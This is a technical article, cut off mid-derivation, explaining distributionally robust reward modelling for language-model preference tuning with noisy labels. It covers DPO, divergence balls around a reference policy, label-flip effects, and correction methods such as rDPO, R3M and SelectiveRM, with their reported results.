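# Distributionally robust reward modelling with noisy preference labels and a divergence limit around a reference policy

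## Reward models, reference policies and robust optimisation

Distributionally robust reward modelling is a group of methods for tuning a language model on human preferences when some of the preference data may be wrong. Developers ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, and use many thousands of these comparisons to steer the model towards responses that people like. People misread, disagree and change their minds, and many datasets now take their labels from other language models, which also make errors. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is an older body of theory, from operations research and statistics, for making decisions when the data may be unreliable. It replaces the single distribution that the data suggest with a set of nearby distributions, and looks for the decision whose worst-case result across that set is best.

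Most applications of DRO centre the ambiguity set on the training data. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) also centred one on the language model that tuning starts from, and interpreted its size as a measure of how noisy that model is. Judging the proposal requires some knowledge of the usual tuning pipeline, the ways to measure distance between distributions, and the textbook form of the robust problem.

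### From one comparison to a tuned model

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Response $a$ gives correct instructions, response $b$ digresses into the history of kettles, and an annotator marks $a$ as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases that such a pair usually passes through.

Before the comparison, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a pre-trained model to imitate good responses. The result is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. They sample $a$ and $b$ from this policy and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for later. With a public dataset, the original SFT model is often unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute to the preferred responses alone, so $a$ is used both as a text to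 imitate and as the winner of a comparison.

Next comes the reward model, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to each response. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Standard reward modelling picks the scores that make the observed labels most likely. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, it minimises the log loss

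$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with equal weight on every comparison. If the reward model scores $a$ one point above $b$, it puts the chance of the annotator's choice at $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. Had the annotator marked $b$, the same scores would have added 1.31.

Predicted preferences depend only on differences in reward, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change them. The model also allows for honest disagreement. When the reward for $b$ is one point lower, the model still predicts that 27% of choices will go to $b$, so a minority vote does not prove that a label is bad.

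In the last phase developers tune the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the reference policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for each prompt, is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, and the objective averages it over prompts. The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov and colleagues. It keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

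The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective for a single prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

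The kettle example illustrates the effect of $\beta$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the only possible responses, the reference policy produces the good one with probability 0.2, and the reward gap is one point.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the good response after tuning | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

A smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further from the reference policy. But the value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

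For real language models nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible texts, so developers usually approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Take logarithms of the closed form and solve for the reward:

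$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The log loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the terms in $Z(x)$ cancel. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

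This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so the reward is implicit in the policy.

### Divergences and balls

KL belongs to the family of $\phi$-divergences. For a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$, the divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is $D_\phi(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[\phi(Q/P)]$, an average under $P$ of how far the ratio $Q/P$ is from one. A divergence ball around $P$ is the set of all $Q$ with $D_\phi(Q,P)$ no greater than some radius.

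The simplest useful example is the label on a single pair. If four in five annotators prefer $a$, the label distribution is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The last two columns give the distance from this distribution to two nearby distributions.

| Divergence | $\phi(t)$ | Formula | To $(0.7, 0.3)$ | To $(0.9, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t-t+1$ | $\sum Q\log(Q/P)$ | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | $\sum (Q-P)^2/P$ | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
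| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert Q-P\rvert$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use the chi-squared version for this purpose. With $q$ as the estimated chance that $a$ wins, their ball contains every $p$ such that $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))\le\rho$. At $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.0625$, it contains every probability from 0.7 to 0.9. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 contains the same probabilities. A KL ball of radius 0.03 is lopsided, since it includes 0.7 but not 0.9.

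Radii from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper defines its divergence. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence, but Kim and colleagues do not. The KL divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under $P$. A KL ball of any finite radius around a reference policy therefore excludes every policy that can produce a response the reference policy cannot.

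### The standard robust problem

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, state the general problem as

$$\inf_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\ell(x,Z)].$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathcal{P}$ the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution we are unwilling to rule out. The survey credits the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Sets that fix only a mean and a variance include some very implausible distributions, and in the 2010s researchers turned to balls around a reference distribution, typically the empirical distribution of the data. The radius of the ball is adjustable, and at radius zero the robust problem becomes ordinary training.

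Mandal and colleagues apply the recipe to reward fitting directly:

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{Q\in B_\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_Q(r),$$

where $B_\rho$ is the ball of radius $\rho$ around the preference data in hand, and $\mathcal{L}_Q(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry log loss averaged over $Q$ instead of over those data. The two operations pull in opposite directions. The reward model goes down in loss, the distribution goes up, and that opposition is what makes the result a guarantee: no distribution in the ball can do worse than the value at the optimum.

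One can also pick the distribution that helps the learner most. Kuhn and colleagues call this the optimistic counterpart of DRO and note that it recovers many estimators from robust statistics, which deals with outliers and contaminated data. The same optimism underlies exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning.

An example with ten equally weighted comparisons shows how much the direction of reweighting matters. The reward model agrees with nine of the labels by a margin of one point, at a loss of 0.31 each, and disagrees with the tenth by the same margin, at a loss of 1.31. The average loss is 0.41. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the total weight to move. Adverse reweighting moves it onto the tenth comparison, which doubles that comparison's weight and raises the average loss to 0.51. Favourable reweighting removes all weight from the tenth comparison and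 lowers the average to 0.31. The better choice depends on why the tenth loss is high. Adverse reweighting helps prepare the model if the comparison represents a kind of prompt that is rare in the data but common in use, but it trains the model to repeat an error if the annotator chose the wrong response by mistake.

### Pairwise and pointwise noise

Wu and colleagues divide faulty data into two kinds, using film reviews as an example. Pairwise noise is a mislabelled comparison, as when an annotator ranks a worse review above a better one. Pointwise noise is an item that is itself low-quality, such as a review full of meaningless chatter.

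Pairwise noise enters through the log loss, whether that loss is used to train a separate reward model or in DPO. Pointwise noise enters through supervised fine-tuning and reaches the later phases through the reference policy. Each can occur without the other. If two very poor responses are ranked correctly, the comparison is still accurate, but a model fine-tuned on the preferred one learns to write poorly. Ranking two excellent responses in the wrong order corrupts the comparison but barely affects fine-tuning.

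When developers fine-tune on the preferred responses, a flipped label also puts the worse response into the fine-tuning data, so label noise and noise in the fine-tuning data can occur together. To isolate the effect of pointwise noise, Wu and colleagues corrupted only the fine-tuning data and left the DPO comparisons unchanged.

### Measures of success

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response receives the higher reward. For a policy trained with DPO, this is the implicit reward. Random guessing scores 50% on average. People provide the test labels too, so even a perfect reward model would score below 100% on any test set with disagreements or errors.

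Win rate, which compares texts rather than scores, is how often a judge prefers the tuned policy's response to a baseline response. In most of this literature the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4. On the Anthropic HH dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, the baseline is the response that the annotator preferred. Rafailov and colleagues checked the judge against people on summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% of the time when it was not. Because changing the prompt reversed the result, small differences in win rate are weak evidence. On individual judgments for this comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time.

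Plotting reward against KL divergence requires a task whose true reward is known, so researchers usually use an artificial one. The policy continues IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provides the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with different settings, pausing every 100 steps to measure each policy's average reward and its KL from the reference policy. A method is better if it achieves a higher reward at the same KL. Comparing reward alone would be misleading, because a method can gain slightly more reward by moving much further from the reference policy.

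*RewardBench* (2024) is a public benchmark for measuring preference accuracy. It supplies one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt, counts a success when the reward model scores the chosen one higher, and averages over sections such as chat, safety and reasoning. Mandal and colleagues also use it to evaluate tuned policies, counting a success when the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. This measure differs from DPO's implicit reward, which divides by the probability under the reference policy. Comparing raw probabilities also favours short responses, because each additional word multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

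*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder successor. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of its 1,865 cases compare one chosen response with three rejected ones, which lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing to 25%. *RewardBench 2* reports that accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. For reinforcement learning, it describes a high score as necessary but not sufficient. A robust reward model that gains a few points on such a benchmark therefore may not yield a better policy.

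### Four places for a ball

A divergence ball needs a centre, and the pipeline offers several.

The ball can be centred on the reference policy, in which case it contains distributions over responses. Wu and colleagues' RM-DRO objective maximises expected reward within such a ball.

The uncertainty can be in the preference data, as in the minimax problem of Mandal and colleagues, where the uncertainty set contains reweighted or shifted versions of the dataset. Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, places a second ball around the distribution of comparisons. Kim and colleagues object that a ball over the whole dataset mixes changes in which prompts occur, which responses the model gives, and which response people prefer. The worst case may then put heavy weight on rare prompts and responses, which makes training too cautious on common ones.

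Their alternative places a separate ball around each label and holds the prompts and responses fixed. The worst case is then simple to compute because it is the end of the interval with the higher loss. For the kettle pair, with a reward model that favours $a$, it is 0.7. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea from pairs to rankings of several responses.

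Lastly, the ambiguity set can be centred on the fitted reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this approach to account for differences in what users value. Its ambiguity set contains distributions over reward functions, and their distance from the centre depends on how much probability must move between reward functions and how far. For each prompt, the set reduces to a set of possible average rewards. The policy objective has no explicit KL penalty, because the robust correction changes the reward signal directly.

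## What wrong labels do to a standard reward model

A robust objective has to beat ordinary maximum likelihood on the same faulty labels, and some faults do ordinary maximum likelihood less harm than one might expect. The mildest is a random swap. Suppose annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $p$, and an accident unrelated to the pair then reverses each recorded label with probability $e$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model label noise this way. A recorded label favours $a$ if the annotator chose $a$ and no swap followed, or if the annotator chose $b$ and a swap did:

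$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $e=0.2$, the recorded preference rate is $0.6\times0.9+0.2=0.74$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. While $e$ is below one half, the majority's choice in the clean labels is still the majority's choice in the noisy ones. Standard reward modelling, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair, therefore ranks the two responses correctly but gets the size of the gap wrong. The shrinkage is uneven. At $e=0.2$:

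| Clean preference $p$ | Noisy preference $\tilde p$ | Clean gap | Noisy gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

The noisy labels cannot imply a gap above $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 1.39 here, however obvious the better response is. This causes a small problem when a prompt has three or more responses. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each with probability 0.9, the clean gap between $a$ and $c$ is 4.39. The noisy labels imply gaps of 1.05 between $a$ and $b$, 1.05 between $b$ and $c$, and 1.34 between $a$ and $c$, and no set of scores can match all three. The fitted scores can only approximate these gaps, but they keep the right order if every pair appears equally often.

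At a fixed $\beta$, smaller reward gaps keep the tuned policy closer to the reference policy. In the kettle example with $\beta=1$, a gap of 2.20 raises the probability of the good response from 0.2 to 0.69, while a gap of 1.05 raises it only to 0.42. For this pair, the noise has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 2.1. Dividing $\beta$ by 2.1 would correct this pair but overshoot on close pairs, which lost less of their gap. Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

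### When the ranking fails too

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the 0.74 never appears in the training data. The model can recover it only by averaging across pairs it treats as similar. A large network can instead fit the wrong labels one by one.

Noisy labels also increase the amount of data needed, even without overfitting. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate from their error bounds that, at a flip rate of $e$, a method that corrects for noise needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

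Flip rates that vary between prompts also distort the relative sizes of reward gaps. Suppose people prefer the better response with probability 0.9 in both casual chat and medical advice, but labels flip 5% of the time in chat and 40% of the time in medicine. The fitted reward gap is then 1.82 in chat and 0.32 in medicine. Tuning moves the policy much further on chat, although the underlying preferences are equally strong.

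Annotators also make systematic errors. Someone who always picks the longer response errs in favour of length, and more labels from that person reinforce the bias. If annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one more than half the time, the flip rate for that type of pair is above one half, and the reward model will learn the wrong order even with unlimited data. Outside language, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward on two robotic control datasets and found that 55% and 60% of the labels contradicted it.

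*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces a single flip rate with a separate flip probability for each comparison. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates this probability from the content and the relation between the two responses.

### How often annotators disagree

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025) found that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Agreement was lower in studies of more subjective qualities. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 56% of the time on which argument was more persuasive. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, three pairs of raters agreed on 49%, 61% and 63% of preferences.

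*SocialArena* (2026) gave each sample to three annotators, who chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of samples, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and none agreed on 8.3%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% if everyone guessed.

Agreement rates alone cannot separate honest disagreement from error, so these figures don't determine flip rates. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently at rate $e$, they agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$. Agreement of 80% then implies a flip rate of 11%, and agreement of 58% implies 30%. But two error-free annotators would also agree 58% of the time if 70% of people preferred one response.

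Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose the errors either. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants choose between responses and then justify their choices. On four of each participant's trials, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. They also agreed with the labels in the Anthropic HH dataset 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators reported for the dataset.

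Language models are more consistent annotators, with agreement above 90% between models in *TaP*. But agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since models can share a bias.

Direct estimates of a dataset's error rate have differed widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool for finding suspect labels, to five datasets. The tool flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH and 47.8% of SHP. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) put the share of corrupted comparisons in HH at 1.2%.

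Part of this thirtyfold difference probably comes from counting different units. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH, about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that they treated each response as separately labelled good or bad. If so, a good response that narrowly lost to a better one would look mislabelled even though the comparison was correct. The 1.2% is also open to doubt because it depends on a penalty that Bukharin and colleagues chose by tuning.

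### What flipped labels do in experiments

Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion) as Bradley-Terry reward models on HH after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% of labels swapped, preference accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

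The flip algebra explains most of this pattern, since accuracy depends on the sign of the gap and the flips don't change the sign. Gemma's result is harder to interpret. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but at a flip rate of 32.6% even the smallest gaps should keep only 35% of their size, so a model that keeps half of its average gap may be overconfident.

Wu's best-of-N test gives better evidence of whether the ranking survived in practice, because a change of scale alone could not affect it. For each of 200 prompts, Wu sampled 64 responses, selected the one each corrupted reward model scored highest, and rescored it with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of selection shrank steadily as the swap rate rose and vanished at 50%, so the order of the responses had degraded along with the scale. Yet the scores the corrupted models gave to their own top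 responses kept rising as the number of samples grew. The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 with unswapped labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped. The evaluator in this test is itself a model trained on HH, so the results measure departure from the original labels rather than from the truth.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, found a similarly slow decline in accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were. A random label ranks the two responses correctly about half the time, so making half of the labels random corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 25%. Accuracy fell least on safety comparisons.

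Errors in the test labels pull measured accuracy toward 50%, following the formula for $\tilde p$. If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that correctly ranks 90% of pairs will score 74%. Two models ten points apart in true accuracy will differ by only six points on such a test.

Evidence is mixed on which flipped labels do the most damage. Wu swapped 30% of labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward gaps or those with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. But in simulated robotics, Bukharin and colleagues found that flipping the clearest quarter of the pairs cut a policy's return to between 8% and 21% of its return with the true reward. In that setup, the policy trains repeatedly on the learned reward and collects new data, so errors may compound in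 a way that they don't in a single fit to HH. Neither result therefore settles the question for language models.

### Corrections that assume one flip rate

If the flip rate is known, the most direct correction is to build it into the likelihood. The reward model predicts $p$, the formula turns that into $\tilde p$, and training fits $\tilde p$ to the noisy labels. With a correct noise model and enough data, the reward that best fits the noisy labels is the true one, even though this loss is, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels.

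Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing instead. It treats each recorded label as right with probability $1-e$ and wrong with probability $e$. Writing $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the recorded winner preferred, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed, the smoothed loss is

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}} = (1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w).$$

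Chowdhury and colleagues replace the plus sign with a minus sign and rescale:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2e}.$$

They call the method robust DPO (rDPO), and the same formula works for a separate reward model. Averaged over random flips, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The effect is easiest to see on the example pair, where 74% of recorded labels favour $a$:

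| Loss, with $e$ set to 0.2 | Fitted preference for $a$ | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased (rDPO) | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Label smoothing applies the flip formula a second time, so with plentiful data it makes the shrinkage worse. It helps when data are scarce, because it limits how far any one label, including a wrong one, can push the gap. On a pair with a single label, the standard loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but the smoothed loss reaches its minimum at a gap of 1.39.

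By contrast, the unbiased loss has a gradient on each label that never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, or one third at $e=0.2$, so it keeps widening the gap even when the model already agrees with the label. If the label is wrong, it pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO would. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on most labels being correct.

The assumed flip rate also has to be right. In the example, setting $e=0.1$ when the truth is 0.2 recovers a preference of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Setting $e=0.3$ gives a target of 1.1, which is not a probability, so the loss falls without limit as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate below one half in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

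They first tested the method on the IMDb film-review task, with 40% of labels flipped. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model and tuned with PPO, the unbiased loss reached 0.94, label smoothing 0.87 and the standard loss 0.78. So smoothing helped when there was a separate reward model but hurt DPO. These tests suit the unbiased loss, because the flips were random and the experimenters chose the rate.

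The rate of wrong labels in HH is unknown, so the rDPO paper tried four values and chose 0.1 based on accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO raised the win rate 51.2% above the supervised model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Wu and colleagues later used rDPO as a baseline for Dr. DPO.

### A separate correction for each pair

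Bukharin and colleagues assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong, possibly through malice. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the reward gap of each comparison and charges a penalty for using it. If $g_i$ is the reward model's gap in favour of the recorded winner, the loss on that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\lvert\delta_i\rvert.$$

A positive $\delta_i$ accounts for a surprising label without changing the rewards. Training alternates between updating the reward model and setting each correction to its best value, which has a closed form:

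$$\delta_i=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-g_i,\;0\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, for instance, the correction is positive only when the reward model gives the recorded label a probability below 0.2. In standard training, the pull of a contradicted label approaches a maximum strength of one as the contradiction grows. Substituting the correction back into the loss shows that R3M caps this pull at $\lambda$, so a flagged pair still moves the reward model, here with a strength of 0.8. The method needs no flip rate, but $\lambda$ has to be tuned.

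Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward estimate converges to the truth if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate, even 1%, violates that condition. The theorem also sets the penalty at $1/n$ on a loss averaged over $n$ pairs, which is the same as $\lambda=1$ in the formula above. At that value, any correction adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss, so every $\delta_i$ is zero and R3M reduces to maximum likelihood with the same bound on the rewards. The theorem therefore does little to distinguish R3M from standard reward modelling, and the case for R3M rests on its experiments.

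In simulated robotics, R3M improved most clearly on standard training when labels were noisiest on close pairs. At the highest noise setting, it raised the return from 36% to 65% of the level reached with the true reward on one task, from 53% to 66% on another and from 79% to 89% on the third. With labels flipped on the clearest 6% of pairs, R3M did slightly worse than standard training on one of the three tasks.

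In the language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues added the corrections to DPO, trained Llama-2-7B on the original labels, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the resulting models with the supervised reference model on 800 prompts per task. The table gives win rates and the reported intervals over three training runs.

| Method | Dialogue (HH) | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.2% ± 3.9 | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
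| R3M with DPO | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 62.3% ± 0.2 |
| SLiC-HF, which uses a hinge loss | 62.6% ± 1.5 | 59.5% ± 0.5 |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful pairs | 53.3% ± 0.7 | 63.2% ± 0.7 |

R3M beat DPO on both tasks, but the intervals for dialogue overlap, and SLiC-HF, which has no explicit model of label noise, did about as well there. Filtering did slightly better on summarisation but took twice as much training. R3M flagged 1.2% of dialogue pairs and 10.8% of summarisation pairs, and Claude agreed with the recorded label less often on flagged pairs than on others. R3M still beat DPO when Bukharin and colleagues flipped a further 10% or 20% of labels at random. The dialogue reference model was trained on the preferred responses, including any wrongly labelled as preferred.

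### Leaving suspect labels out

SelectiveRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, goes further and excludes suspect labels. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. One distribution consists of responses with their recorded labels, and the other consists of the same responses with the reward model's predictions. Matching labelled response $i$ to the prediction for response $j$ costs

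$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(y_i,\hat r_j),$$

where $z$ is a fixed numerical representation of the prompt and response, $y_i$ is the recorded label, $\hat r_j$ is the predicted reward and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the label fits the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every item, but SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a share $\kappa$ of the total and leaves out the items that match worst. Suppose the correct kettle instructions are labelled "bad", while the model gives high scores to all similar instructions. Every possible match is then poor, so the item probably goes unmatched and doesn't affect that update. Pan and colleagues set $\kappa$ to one minus the noise rate estimated by Cleanlab, and repeat the matching as the reward model changes.

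To test it, they turned the ratings in three datasets into good-or-bad labels, flipped 20% of the training labels, and trained a small network on top of a frozen language model. The figures are mean squared errors on unflipped test labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Full transport | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
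| Partial transport, ignoring text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error of the 17 methods tested, but the runner-up, ILDE, was close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training remains when its cost function ignores text similarity, so leaving items out matters more than the semantic matching that motivates the design. Performance declined gradually as noise increased. On HelpSteer, the error rose from 0.056 with 5% of labels flipped to 0.063 with 20%.

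Pan and colleagues also tuned two policies with the resulting reward models and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the policies' safety on three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT and from 0.658 to 0.684 on DAN. LLaMA2-7B's scores rose by between 0.012 and 0.036.

These results can be compared only indirectly with those for rDPO and R3M. SelectiveRM's baseline predicts a label for each response separately instead of using the Bradley-Terry model, and the experiments include no pairwise comparisons. Pan and colleagues argue that real noise depends on the individual example, but they describe their test noise with one flip rate for good labels and another for bad ones.

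The paper's guarantee covers only the items the method keeps. It also requires a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but the implementation uses cross-entropy loss, which has neither property. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are. A systematic error shared by many similar examples would pass the filter, and a correct label on an unusual response could be filtered out.

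## The objective with a divergence ball around the reference policy

rDPO, R3M and SelectiveRM all change how recorded labels shape the reward. RM-DRO, short for "reward modelling DRO", starts from a reward model that developers have already fitted, and limits how far tuning can move the policy. Wu and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_\phi(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\eta.$$

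Wu and colleagues argue that pointwise noise makes the reference policy unreliable, so developers should look for a better tuned policy some distance away from it. The radius $\eta$ of the divergence ball sets that distance. They call the solution a worst case, although it is the policy in the ball with the highest expected reward.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Take a single prompt, and let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ be an average over responses from the reference policy. The unknown is a whole distribution, which is awkward to optimise directly. Dividing by the reference policy turns it into a weight for each response, the likelihood ratio

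$$L(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A response with a weight of 2 is twice as likely after tuning as before. The expected reward is now $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[rL]$, and the KL divergence is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\phi(L)]$ with $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$. The weights must also average one, so that the new probabilities sum to one:

$$\max_{L\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[rL]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\phi(L)]\le\eta,\quad\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L]=1.$$

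The expected reward is linear in $L$ and the set of permitted weights is convex, so the method of Lagrange multipliers works well here. With a multiplier $\beta\ge0$ for the radius and another, $\alpha$, for the normalisation, the problem becomes

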